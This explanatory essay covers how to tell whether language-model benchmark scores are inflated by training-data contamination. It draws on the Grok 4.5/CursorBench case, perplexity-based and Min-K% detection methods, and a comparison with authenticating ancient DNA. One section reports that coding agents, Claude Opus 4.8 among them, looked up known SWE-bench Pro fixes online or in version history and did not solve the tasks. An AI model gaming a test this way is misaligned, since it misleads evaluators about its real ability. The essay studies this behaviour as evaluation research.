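# Testing whether an AI benchmark score reflects memorized training data

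## What it means for a benchmark score to be contaminated

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and the people who build or buy language models use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. To keep such measurements reliable, machine learning developers have long divided their examples into a training split, from which the model learns, and a test split, which they hold back for scoring. The two are harder to keep separate for language models, which learn from text gathered across the web, where many benchmarks are also published. Researchers call it contamination when benchmark items, their answers or reworded versions of them end up in a model's training data. The model's score may then overstate how well it would do on new problems of the same kind, but it may also be accurate, and it is hard to tell which.

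In July 2026, Cursor reported that training data for Grok 4.5 had contaminated the model's results on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house coding benchmark. SpaceXAI had just released Grok 4.5, a model for coding and office work and its first since buying Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The launch results left out CursorBench. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor explained that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally been included in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. "The exact impact is unclear," the company wrote. It had removed the data for future models and was preparing a larger update of the test.

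Keeping a benchmark's tasks off the web protects them from web scrapers, but it does much less to protect them from a training pipeline that draws on files from the company that made the benchmark. CursorBench's tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) described the benchmark as "completely avoiding train-set contamination" because the tasks did not come from public repositories. However, Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor.

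Without the footnote, an outsider would probably have found very little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, copies its CursorBench figures from Cursor's public leaderboard. An outsider could have compared Grok 4.5's rank there with its rank on other benchmarks. The newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*, reported that Grok 4.5 scored 64.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a public coding benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. A large lead over Opus 4.8 on CursorBench would therefore have looked odd, but it could have had an innocent explanation, since a model that learned from so many Cursor sessions ought to be good at the kind of work people do in Cursor.

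Testing Grok 4.5 on new tasks might have helped, but the table for CursorBench 4.0, which Cursor published later, lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 and not Grok 4.5. Even if Grok 4.5 had been listed, a lower score on the new version would not have been enough evidence, because the new tasks are harder for all models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort scored 47.7% on the version 3.2 leaderboard, where Cursor repeated its warning about Grok 4.5, and 22.2% on version 4.0. Only a much larger drop than those of comparable models would have suggested that the snapshot had raised Grok 4.5's earlier score.

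### Tokens, training and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

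Benchmark items can enter the training data at either stage. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) adds that a model can also be exposed to test items after release, through people's conversations with it. If the developer later trains on those conversations, the training data will include those items.

The same probabilities give a measure of how well a model predicts a particular text. For a text x made of T tokens, the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn:

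log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

Longer texts have lower log-likelihoods simply because they have more tokens. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging, and then undoes the logarithm:

perplexity(x) = exp(−log p(x) / T)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, the log-likelihood is about −4.16, and the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If repeated training on that text raised all four probabilities to 0.95, the perplexity would fall to about 1.05.

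Low perplexity can be a sign of exposure, meaning that a model was trained on a given item in some form, but it can also be a sign of skill. Cursor chose the base model for its Composer 2 partly by measuring candidates' perplexity on its internal codebase. In an experiment with a smaller model, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that a lower loss (the negative average log-likelihood, whose exponential is perplexity) predicted higher reward in later reinforcement learning. Once a copy of the codebase has entered the training data, perplexity on that code can also fall because of exposure, and perplexity alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

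### What the model may have seen

Some forms of exposure could help a model much more than others. The training data may contain only the question, for example from a web page that reproduces an exam without its answer key. Cheng and colleagues call this "text contamination", and they call it "text-label contamination" when the training data also contains the answer.

Training data can also contain a benchmark's answers without its questions. SWE-bench and related benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed in public repositories, so the repository contains the fixed code even if it doesn't include the bug report. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, OpenAI stopped reporting results on one version, SWE-bench Verified, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. Questions and answers may appear verbatim or reworded, and checks that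 look for matching text miss the reworded ones.

The Cursor snapshot does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The closest in the survey is benchmark-level contamination, in which the model trains on part of a benchmark's source material. The snapshot contains the answer to a task if it was taken after an engineer fixed the bug in question. Otherwise, it contains only context, such as file names, conventions, and how the parts of the program call one another. Cursor's footnote gives no dates, but a snapshot of a whole codebase probably contains the answers to some tasks and only the context for others.

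### Finding the answer during the test

Contamination happens in training, but a coding agent, meaning a model that can run commands and browse while it works, can also find the answer during the test. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor's Jain had an auditing model read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, doing so in 57% of all attempts. In another 9%, it found the later fix in the version history bundled with the code. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same two methods.

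Jain then removed the history, blocked the network except for package downloads, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain treats these gaps as a proxy for the effect of lookup. This seems right, though the gaps may be slightly larger than that effect, because blocking the network also removes access to documentation that a working programmer would consult.

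The 73.0% score may also be contaminated, because blocking the network doesn't stop a model from recalling a fix it learned in training. Auditing transcripts worked well for detecting lookups, but it is much less useful here because a model that recalls a fix makes no web request for an auditor to find.

### From exposure to a higher score

Suppose a model was exposed to a fraction α of a benchmark's items. Let s0 be the accuracy it would have on those items without the benefit of exposure, and s1 its accuracy on them with that benefit. If all items are equally hard, s0 is also its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, and the total score is

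S = (1 − α)s0 + αs1

Suppose a model saw 20 of a benchmark's 100 items during training (α = 0.2), and it solves 60% of the items it never saw (s0 = 0.6) and 90% of the items it did see (s1 = 0.9). It then solves 48 of the 80 unseen items and 18 of the 20 seen items, for a score of 66%. Without exposure, it would have solved 12 of those 20 and scored 60%. The inflation is the difference between the two scores, which is 6 percentage points here and α(s1 − s0) in general.

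A leaderboard shows only the 66%. An exposed fraction α of 0.6 with a much weaker benefit, s1 = 0.7, produces the same score, and so does an unexposed model that can solve 66% of the items. Knowing α limits the possible inflation but doesn't determine it. If α is 0.2, s0 must be at least 0.575 because s1 cannot exceed 1, so inflation could be zero or as much as 8.5 points.

The estimate of inflation depends heavily on the assumption of equal difficulty. If the 20 exposed items happened to be easy, and the model would have solved 16 of them unaided, the inflation would be 2 points instead of 6, even though the visible results would still be 48 out of 80 and 18 out of 20.

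In every version of this calculation, s0 is unknown because it describes a model that does not exist, the same model trained without the exposed items. To measure it directly, a developer would have to repeat the training run. For a model like Grok 4.5 that would be very expensive, which may be why even Cursor, which had both the benchmark and the leaked code, could only call the impact unclear.

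Exposure, memorization and inflation are distinct, though people often conflate them. A model has been exposed to a benchmark item if the item was in its training data. It has memorized the item if it has stored item-specific content that lets it reproduce or answer the item without solving it. Exposure does not always lead to memorization, since a question can appear once among trillions of training tokens and leave nothing usable in the model. Memorization does not always raise the score either. The model may be able to reproduce a question whose answer was not in its training data, or it may have memorized the answer to a problem it would have solved anyway.

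A score can also be inflated when the model has memorized no test items, which may partly explain the Grok 4.5 case. A model that knows how Cursor's code is laid out will find the faulty file sooner, but it still has to understand the fault and repair it. This advantage skews CursorBench's comparison between models, because the other models had not had the same exposure to the code. It is arguably hardly cheating, since an engineer with a month in the codebase has the same advantage over a new hire.

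Cheng and colleagues cite work by Dekoninck and others that labels overlap between a benchmark and the training data "non-contamination" when it does not improve performance. Under that definition, nobody can call a benchmark contaminated until they have measured the effect on the score, which is usually harder than detecting the overlap. It seems better to use "contamination" to mean only that benchmark material is in the training data, and to measure score inflation separately.

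### Searching the training data

To establish exposure directly, a developer splits each test item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and searches the training data for them. For example, "the train leaves the station at noon" contains three five-word n-grams, the first of which is "the train leaves the station". The developer then applies a rule for how much overlap makes an item count as contaminated.

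Rules for matching test items to training data vary. According to the survey, Brown and colleagues in 2020 checked whether each token of a test item fell inside an n-gram from the training data. Touvron and colleagues in 2023 allowed a limited number of mismatched tokens, which catches lightly edited copies, and Singh and colleagues in 2024 counted only the longest matching stretch. Rules that accept short matches tend to flag stock phrases that aren't evidence of contamination, while rules that require long matches miss edited items.

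All of this requires the training data, which developers of leading models seldom publish. Outsiders sometimes search for test items online instead, and infer that the model probably trained on any that are easy to find. That is a reasonable guess for an old public benchmark, but the method doesn't work for CursorBench because outsiders have no items to search for.

### Testing the model instead

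Testers are then left with the model's behaviour, and how much of it they can examine depends on their access. Someone who has the weights can compute the perplexity of any text, train the model further and inspect its internals. Cursor had this access to Kimi K2.5, the model on which it built Composer 2. The survey uses "white-box" for access to the weights and also for access to the training data, although the two are different. Other testers can get token probabilities through a developer's programming interface but not the weights. They can still calculate log-likelihoods if the interface returns probabilities for the text they supply. The survey calls this gray-box access. Many users have only black-box access, which means they get only text and have to work from the model's replies to their prompts.

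With any of these kinds of access, the tester can only infer contamination statistically. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model had never been exposed. A tester who treats every p-value below 0.05 as evidence of contamination will wrongly flag about one in twenty unexposed models (false positives). Power is the probability that the test detects contamination when it exists. Power tends to fall as the exposed fraction α falls, because more of the items are clean (four in five at α = 0.2) and they dilute the signal from the exposed ones.

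## How chemical damage authenticates ancient DNA

Geneticists who study ancient bones face a similar problem. Their samples often contain contaminating DNA, which they may have to detect from the sequence data alone. People leave DNA on whatever they touch, so a bone usually carries some from the excavators and curators who handled it. According to *Re-inventing ancient human DNA* (Knapp, Lalueza-Fox and Hofreiter, 2015), the first published sequence of ancient human DNA, supposedly from a 2,400-year-old Egyptian mummy, turned out to be modern contamination.

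Clean rooms and sterile equipment reduce contamination in the laboratory, but they don't remove DNA that was already on the bone. Software can filter out most microbial DNA because it rarely matches the human genome, but modern human DNA does match and may be almost identical to the dead person's. Researchers therefore look for chemical damage, which builds up in old DNA and is usually rare in recent DNA.

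### How DNA decays after death

DNA has two strands of bases, in which cytosine (C) pairs with guanine (G) and adenine (A) with thymine (T). Living cells repair their DNA, but after death the repairs stop and the molecules break into fragments, typically shorter than 100 base pairs. The breaks often leave a short overhang of unpaired bases at the end of a fragment. Cytosine in these overhangs tends to lose an amino group (deamination) and become uracil, which sequencing machines read as thymine. *AuthentiCT* (Peyrégne and Peter, 2020) puts the rate of deamination in overhangs at about a hundred times the rate in paired DNA. When researchers align the fragments with a reference genome, they find T in place of C unusually often at the ends and less often further in.

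The exact pattern depends on how the laboratory prepares the DNA for sequencing, a step called library preparation. Each strand runs from a 5′ end to a 3′ end. In double-stranded preparation, an enzyme cuts off overhanging 3′ ends and fills in the missing strand opposite overhanging 5′ ends. It inserts A opposite a uracil, whereas it would insert G opposite an undamaged cytosine. The sequences then show C-to-T changes at the 5′ end and G-to-A changes at the 3′ end. Single-stranded preparation turns each strand into a separate library molecule and gives C-to-T changes at both ends, as *Schmutzi* (Renaud, Slon and colleagues, 2015) describes.

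C-to-T changes at the 5′ end of DNA fragments are a better sign of age than fragment length. *Temporal Patterns of Nucleotide Misincorporations and DNA Fragmentation in Ancient DNA* (Sawyer, Krause and colleagues, 2012) checked both in animal and Neanderthal remains between 18 and about 60,000 years old. The rate of C-to-T changes had a correlation of 0.87 with age. Length had no significant correlation with age, because DNA breaks up soon after death and some remains less than a century old already had very short fragments. Among samples with no unusual treatment, the C-to-T rate was at most 5% in those up to 117 years old and at least 11% in those at least 500 years old.

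The exceptions were nine gorillas, about a century old, that people had roasted over a fire and buried for a few months before collectors took them. Eight of them had rates between 6% and 16%, so some looked as old as a medieval horse. Temperature also matters in less extreme cases. Porrelli, Fornasiero and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments*, sequenced 573 dried barley and rice plants collected over 220 years. Deamination depended mainly on the temperature where the plant had grown, though the effect differed between the two genera. Damage is therefore a poor measure of age, but authentication needs only a clear difference between old DNA and recent contamination.

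### Turning damage into an estimate

Suppose that 40% of the genuine molecules in a sample show damage at a given end and that modern molecules show none. If only 30% of all the fragments show damage there, modern DNA must be diluting the signal. Writing c for the modern share of the fragments,

observed rate = (1 − c) × genuine rate

so c = 1 − 0.30/0.40, or 25%.

Researchers can count the observed damage rate, but the genuine rate is harder to get because they don't know which fragments are genuine. The conditional method estimates the genuine rate at one end from fragments that show damage at the other end, since those are very probably old. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 fragments are old and the other 250 are modern and undamaged. Of the old fragments, 300 have damage at the first end, 300 at the second, and 120 at both. The estimated genuine rate at the second end is therefore 120/300 =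 40%, while the observed rate is 300/1,000 = 30%.

*Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary* (Posth, Wißing and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method's two assumptions. One is that the modern DNA has no damage. If 10% of the modern molecules in the example had damage at each end, the observed rate would be 32.5%, the conditional rate would be about 37.7%, and the contamination estimate would fall from 25% to about 14%.

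The other assumption is that damage at one end of a molecule is independent of damage at the other. This fails if some parts of a bone have decayed more than others. Suppose a sample has no contamination, but half its molecules have a damage rate of 60% at each end and the other half 20%. The overall rate is 40%. Molecules with damage at one end come mostly from the badly decayed half, so their rate at the other end is 50%. The formula then wrongly gives a contamination estimate of 20%.

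### AuthentiCT and PyDamage

Peyrégne and Peter designed AuthentiCT to use the whole fragment, not just its ends. They had noticed that C-to-T changes in the interior of ancient fragments tend to occur side by side, perhaps because short stretches there had also come unpaired. AuthentiCT represents an ancient fragment with a hidden Markov model, in which each position has one of several unseen states: an overhang at either end, an unpaired stretch inside, or paired DNA. Cytosine has one damage rate in overhangs and unpaired stretches, and another in paired DNA. For modern fragments, the model uses only a constant rate of mismatches from sequencing errors and ordinary genetic differences.

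For each fragment X, the program computes its probability under both models and combines them:

P(X) = c × P(X if modern) + (1 − c) × P(X if old)

It then finds the value of c that makes the whole set of fragments most probable and derives a 95% confidence interval from how quickly the fit worsens on either side of that value.

Peyrégne and Peter tested AuthentiCT on mixtures of Neanderthal and modern DNA in known proportions. With 100,000 sequences, its contamination estimates were 0.4 percentage points too high on average, while those from a simple version of the conditional method were 6.7 points too low. AuthentiCT also performed well with 10,000 sequences, roughly its practical minimum. In simulations with 1,000 sequences, it was least reliable when contamination was below 10%. It works only on single-stranded libraries.

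PyDamage is for a different kind of sample, such as ancient faeces, that contains DNA from many microbes. Researchers assemble the overlapping fragments into longer sequences called contigs and need to know which contigs are old. As Borry, Hübner and colleagues (2021) explain in *PyDamage*, the program counts C-to-T changes at each position up to 35 bases from the 5′ end of the fragments that match a contig. It then fits two curves to the counts. One is flat, with the same rate at every position, which is roughly what sequencing errors or genetic differences from the reference would produce. The other starts high at the end of the fragment and decays inward. The test statistic is

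λ = −2 ln(L₀ / L₁)

where L₀ and L₁ are the likelihoods of the counts under the flat and the decaying curve. The decaying curve has two more adjustable parameters, so it will tend to fit a little better even when there is no damage. The p-value allows for this, and the program also corrects for testing thousands of contigs at once.

In simulations by Borry and colleagues, PyDamage never flagged an undamaged contig and found 87.71% of the damaged ones. Its accuracy improved with more damage, longer contigs and more fragments per contig, so a short contig that fails the test could easily be ancient. Boeckel, Lisovski and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *DNA virus–host patterns in lake and marine environments*, where they used PyDamage on DNA from sediments up to 124,000 years old and kept only contigs of at least 1,000 bases with a predicted accuracy of 0.6 or more.

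### When damage is missing or misleading

Genuine ancient DNA can look modern because of how a laboratory processes it. Uracil makes sequences less accurate, so laboratories sometimes cut it out with an enzyme called uracil-DNA glycosylase. Kraft, Korneliussen and colleagues (2025) note in *AdDeam* that full treatment removes almost all of the damage pattern, while partial treatment leaves a little for authentication. According to the review *Ancient genomics*, some of the enzymes used to copy DNA cannot copy past uracil, so the usual rise in C-to-T changes does not appear.

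Contaminants can also acquire damage, but researchers dispute how quickly. *Evidence of Authentic DNA from Danish Viking Age Skeletons Untouched by Humans* cites a 2006 study by Sampietro and colleagues in which contaminants showed as much damage as ancient DNA after about ten years of storage. It concludes that damage can no longer be used to authenticate ancient DNA. That now seems too pessimistic. Knapp and colleagues point out that the build-up of damage at the ends of fragments became visible only with newer sequencing methods, and Sawyer and colleagues found little of it in untreated remains from the past century. However, Peyrégne and Peter describe a sample from Denisova Cave in Siberia in which the contaminant was probably damaged and AuthentiCT's estimate was too low. The bleach that laboratories use to clean the surface of bones may also damage any contaminating DNA that survives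 it.

Sparse data are a more common difficulty. *Boomerang and bones* reports 9,834 DNA fragments from a human phalanx (a finger or toe bone) found in Obłazowa Cave in Poland. The damage rate at the 5′ end was 4.9%, rising to 15% among fragments with damage at the other end. By the formula above, that implies about 67% contamination. But the 95% confidence interval for the conditional rate ran from 3.2% to 37.9%, as three damaged fragments out of 20 would give, so contamination could be anywhere from zero to 87%. The researchers relied instead on Schmutzi, a program by Renaud and colleagues that also uses genetic differences, which estimated 74% contamination.

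### Checks on mitochondrial and X-chromosome DNA

Because damage can mislead in these ways, laboratories add checks that depend on different assumptions. Mitochondrial DNA is a separate genome that people inherit from their mothers, and normally all of a person's copies are nearly the same. If the fragments from a bone appear to come from two versions, some of the DNA probably came from a second person. Males have only one X chromosome, so two different bases at the same position on a male's X chromosome also suggest contamination.

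These checks also have limits. The X-chromosome check doesn't work for females. The mitochondrial check can misestimate contamination in the rest of the genome, because the ratio of mitochondrial to other DNA may differ between the bone and the contaminant.

Posth and colleagues compared three estimates of contamination in DNA from a Neanderthal thigh bone found in the Hohlenstein–Stadel cave in Germany. The conditional method gave 9.5–11.5%, and a comparison with 256 modern mitochondrial genomes gave 9–11%. The second calculation used the first estimate as its starting point, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The third method, which did not use damage, examined 11 positions where the Neanderthal differs from nearly all living people. At these positions, 23 of 262 sequences carried the modern base, which gives 8.8%, with an interval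 of 5.4–12.2%.

Sometimes the checks disagree. In *North Pontic crossroads*, a study of ancient people from Ukraine, two men had low mitochondrial contamination estimates and high damage rates, but their X-chromosome estimates were above 10%. The researchers kept both men in the analysis and noted the possible contamination. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2021) used the same three kinds of check in *The genomic origins of the Bronze Age Tarim Basin mummies* and dropped one individual because of high contamination.

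### What a good signature needs

Work on ancient DNA suggests four criteria for a signature of contamination or authenticity. One is a known physical cause, which lets researchers predict where the signal will appear and what might destroy it. Deamination, for example, explains both why the changes cluster at the ends of fragments and why one enzyme removes them.

Researchers should also be able to calibrate the signature on samples whose history they know. Fragment length had a plausible cause too, and only calibration showed that it was nearly useless for estimating age. Contaminants should not easily acquire the signature. This is mostly true of chemical damage, but less so after heat, bleach or a century of museum storage. Finally, the signature should give a numerical estimate with error bars, because a bone with 2% modern DNA is far more useful than one with 74%. Without its interval,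 the 67% estimate for the Obłazowa bone would look much more certain than it is.

### Damage marks the genuine molecules

These criteria apply to language models only by analogy, and the analogy is reversed in one important respect. Chemical damage marks the genuine ancient molecules, whereas memorization marks the contaminant, which is the benchmark items the model saw in training, and an answer the model worked out itself has no comparable mark.

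The difference matters most when a test is weak. Peyrégne and Peter tried a strict filter that keeps only fragments with damage close to an end. It kept about 30% of the genuine fragments and 0.4% of the modern ones. From the earlier sample of 750 old and 250 modern fragments, it would keep about 225 old ones and one modern one. The geneticist would lose most of the data, but the remaining fragments would be almost all old.

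Suppose a model was exposed to 20 of a benchmark's 100 items, and a memorization test catches 30% of those 20 and never flags a clean item. Removing the 6 flagged items leaves 94, of which 14 are contaminated, so the contaminated share falls only from 20% to about 15%. A geneticist who misses most of the genuine fragments loses data, but a memorization test that misses most of the exposed items leaves most of the contamination in the benchmark.

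A missing memorization signature therefore does not authenticate a score. The model may never have seen the items, or it may have seen them without the test detecting it. A negative result is more reassuring when the test has more power to detect memorization.

The criterion about acquiring the signature also has to be reversed, so that the signature is hard to produce without exposure to the benchmark. A canary string, a unique random string placed in a benchmark's files, meets this criterion well because no amount of skill would let a model guess it. Low perplexity meets it less well because it can also come from skill.

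## Perplexity and token probabilities

Training a model on a text tends to make that text more predictable to the model, because each weight update favours the tokens that came next. Much of this gain carries over to similar texts, since a model trained on many news reports predicts any news report better. Only the gain specific to one text, such as a higher probability for an unusual name at the exact place where it appears, could indicate that the model was trained on that text. Later training on other texts may reduce this specific gain.

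Suppose a model gives the tokens of a ten-token text these log-probabilities before training on it:

−0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −3.0, −0.3, −0.1, −2.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.4

The ten log-probabilities add up to −6.5, so the loss (the negative average) is 0.65 and the perplexity is exp(0.65), or about 1.92. The fourth and seventh tokens are the least likely, with probabilities of about 5% and 14%. If training raises their log-probabilities to −0.4 and −0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 0.22 and the perplexity to about 1.25.

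A tester sees only one of these two perplexities, and a value of 1.25 could just as well come from a simple text that the model has never seen. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* that models give high probabilities to repetitive text and very simple, short sentences, and that this largely outweighs the effect of training on a text. A tester who flagged every benchmark item with low perplexity would therefore mostly find items that are easy to predict. Researchers have proposed several corrections, which all try to estimate how predictable a text would have been if the model had not trained on it.

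### Comparing a benchmark with seen and unseen texts

One correction works on a whole benchmark. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, computes a log-perplexity for each item d with N tokens,

P(d) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ q(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

where q is the probability the model gives to each token. This is the loss with logarithms to base 2, so the ten-token text scores about 0.94 before training and 0.32 after. Li averages the scores over the benchmark and compares the result with two baselines. The memorized baseline consists of texts that the model almost certainly trained on, and the clean baseline consists of texts written after its release. A benchmark whose average lies close to the memorized baseline is probably contaminated. The baselines have to match the benchmark in source, format and length, because all three affect perplexity.

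Li tried this on OpenAI's GPT-3 and three of Meta's LLaMA models. For three reading-comprehension benchmarks built on Wikipedia passages, Li took the memorized baseline from Wikipedia in the years covered by each model's training data, and the clean baseline from articles created in June and July 2023. The larger models had lower perplexity on the benchmark passages than on the clean articles. On XSum, a benchmark of BBC news stories with summaries, LLaMA-30B's perplexity was even lower than on the memorized baseline. Li found no clear sign of contamination in a sample from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

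For the reading-comprehension benchmarks, Li measured perplexity only on the passages, because there were no new questions and answers to compare with. The result is at most evidence that the models were trained on the passages. A model can be trained on a Wikipedia article without being trained on a benchmark's questions about it.

### Correcting the score of a single text

To judge individual items, a tester needs a correction for each text. One option is to divide the loss L(x) of a text x by the length of the text after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

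zlib score = L(x) / zlib(x)

Lower scores are more suspicious. Suppose two passages of equal length both have a loss of 0.65, but one repeats itself and compresses to 100 bytes while the other compresses to 200. Their scores are 0.65/100 = 0.0065 and 0.65/200 = 0.00325. The second passage is more suspicious because repetition doesn't explain its low loss. However, zlib detects only repetition within the text, so it compresses a well-known proverb about as much as any other sentence of that length.

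A reference model, which is a second language model, does have such knowledge. The tester subtracts its loss from that of the model under test:

reference score = L(x; model) − L(x; reference model)

A proverb has a low loss under both models, so the two losses cancel out. If the reference model's loss on the ten-token text is 0.60, the score is 0.05 before training and −0.38 after.

The reference model should be trained on similar data that excludes the text being tested, which is hard to arrange. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, on 60,000 news summaries and set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of summaries not used in training. With a reference model trained on other summaries from the same collection and categories, the method correctly flagged 18.9% of the training summaries. That fell to less than 5% with reference models trained on somewhat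 different news, not much better than the 3.5% for loss alone.

Mattern and colleagues therefore proposed using near-copies of the text instead of a second model:

neighbour score = L(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(x̃ᵢ)

Here x̃₁ to x̃ₙ are near-copies of x, each with one word replaced by BERT, a model that predicts missing words. If the original word were hidden from BERT, it might replace "great" with "bad" in a film review, so the method leaves the word in place but blurs its internal representation. An unseen text should have a loss close to that of its near-copies, while a text whose exact wording the tested model has memorized should have a much lower loss than they do. In the test on news summaries, this method identified 8.3% of the seen texts. Training on a text probably makes its near-copies more predictable too, which shrinks the difference the method relies on.

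### Looking at the least likely tokens

In the ten-token example, training changed only two tokens, and the other eight diluted the change in the average. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K% Prob that ignores the easy tokens. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely k% of tokens:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/|S|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summing over the tokens in S

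where S is the set of those tokens and |S| is their number. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a seen text contains fewer. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.

The Min-20% score is the average log-probability of the two least likely of the ten tokens. Before training, those two tokens have log-probabilities of −3.0 and −2.0, so the score is −2.5. After training, the two lowest values are both −0.4, from the fourth and tenth tokens, so the score is −0.4. The score rises by 2.1, while the average over all ten tokens rises by 0.43. The larger increase doesn't necessarily make Min-20% a better test, because scores based on a few unlikely tokens also vary more among unseen texts.

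Min-K% Prob doesn't fully solve the original problem. As *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes, it tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. A successor, Min-K%++, compares each token with the alternatives the model was considering at that point. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula for one token:

score(xₜ) = (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

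Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. The method then averages the lowest k% of these scores.

Suppose a model gives the actual next token a probability of 5% at two places in a text. At the first place, it gives 50% to one wrong token and 5% to each of ten others, including the actual one. At the second, it gives 95% to a wrong token. Min-K% Prob scores the actual token the same at both places. Min-K%++ scores it −1.0 at the first and −4.4 at the second, and treats the lower score as much stronger evidence against exposure, because a model that had memorized the text would be unlikely to give a wrong token such a high probability.

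The calculation needs the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary at every position. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* points out that closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide these.

### Why the early results looked good

To test whether these scores work, researchers need texts that they know were or were not in a model's training data. Membership inference is the task of deciding which is the case from the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues used dates to separate seen texts from unseen ones. Their test set, WikiMIA, contains 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which many models have trained on, and 394 about events from 2023 onwards, which the models they tested could not have seen.

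"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" measures success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a method scores a random text from the training data as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On WikiMIA, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. Many researchers then developed new methods and tested them on WikiMIA or similar collections.

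The seen and unseen texts also differ in date, which confounds the comparison. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers that never query a language model. On WikiMIA, with 5% of the unseen texts wrongly flagged, the best published method, Min-K%++, caught 43.2% of the seen texts. A blind rule based only on the dates mentioned in each text caught 52.3%, and a blind classifier based on which words appeared caught 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the best published results on all eight test sets in the paper, though sometimes only narrowly.

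In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently found the same problem. Their classifier, which used only word counts, had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, and its most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. Style also distinguished seen from unseen texts. In a collection of book excerpts, for example, contractions such as "didn't" were formatted differently in the two groups.

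Matching the dates more closely reduces the differences but doesn't remove them all. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference's submission template. GPT-4's release and the conference's deadline were both in March.

Given these results, the test sets cannot establish whether the earlier methods detected any exposure. A model may assign low probability to an article about a 2023 event because its training data didn't cover the event. Li's clean baseline has the same weakness. A 2019 article that was not in the training data may still be easier to predict than one from 2023, because the training data included so much else about the same subject. A tester who compares an old benchmark with newly written questions could easily mistake this difference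 for contamination.

### What happens when the texts are comparable

The best remedy is to choose at random which texts the model trains on. The Pile, a public training dataset, has a held-out test split. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared texts from the training and test splits, using the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. For the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, the AUC across the whole dataset was 0.558 for the reference score, 0.521 for Min-K% Prob, 0.515 for zlib, 0.513 for plain loss and 0.511 for near-copies.

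To test how much dates matter, Duan and colleagues then replaced the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles from August 2023 or later. The reference score's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model and the seen texts came from the same sources as before.

In the main comparison, AUCs exceeded 0.6 only on code from GitHub, where they reached 0.717. But Meeus and colleagues found that their word-count classifier reached 0.68 on the same kind of GitHub data without using the model. Programmers copy so much code that removing duplicates leaves mainly unusual files in the unseen group. Some of the apparent success on code therefore probably comes from differences between the seen and unseen files, which makes it weaker evidence that the methods would work on a coding benchmark.

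Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Developers usually train a large model on its data about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. Seen and unseen texts also overlap, because people quote and reuse one another's words. On average, 32.5% of the seven-token sequences in the unseen Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data.

The scores are also very sensitive to wording. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each text from a set the model had seen. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the unseen texts, the reference score flagged less than 1% of the altered ones. Translation can hide exposure too. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions. The models' English scores rose, but Min-K%++ did no better than chance on the English text.

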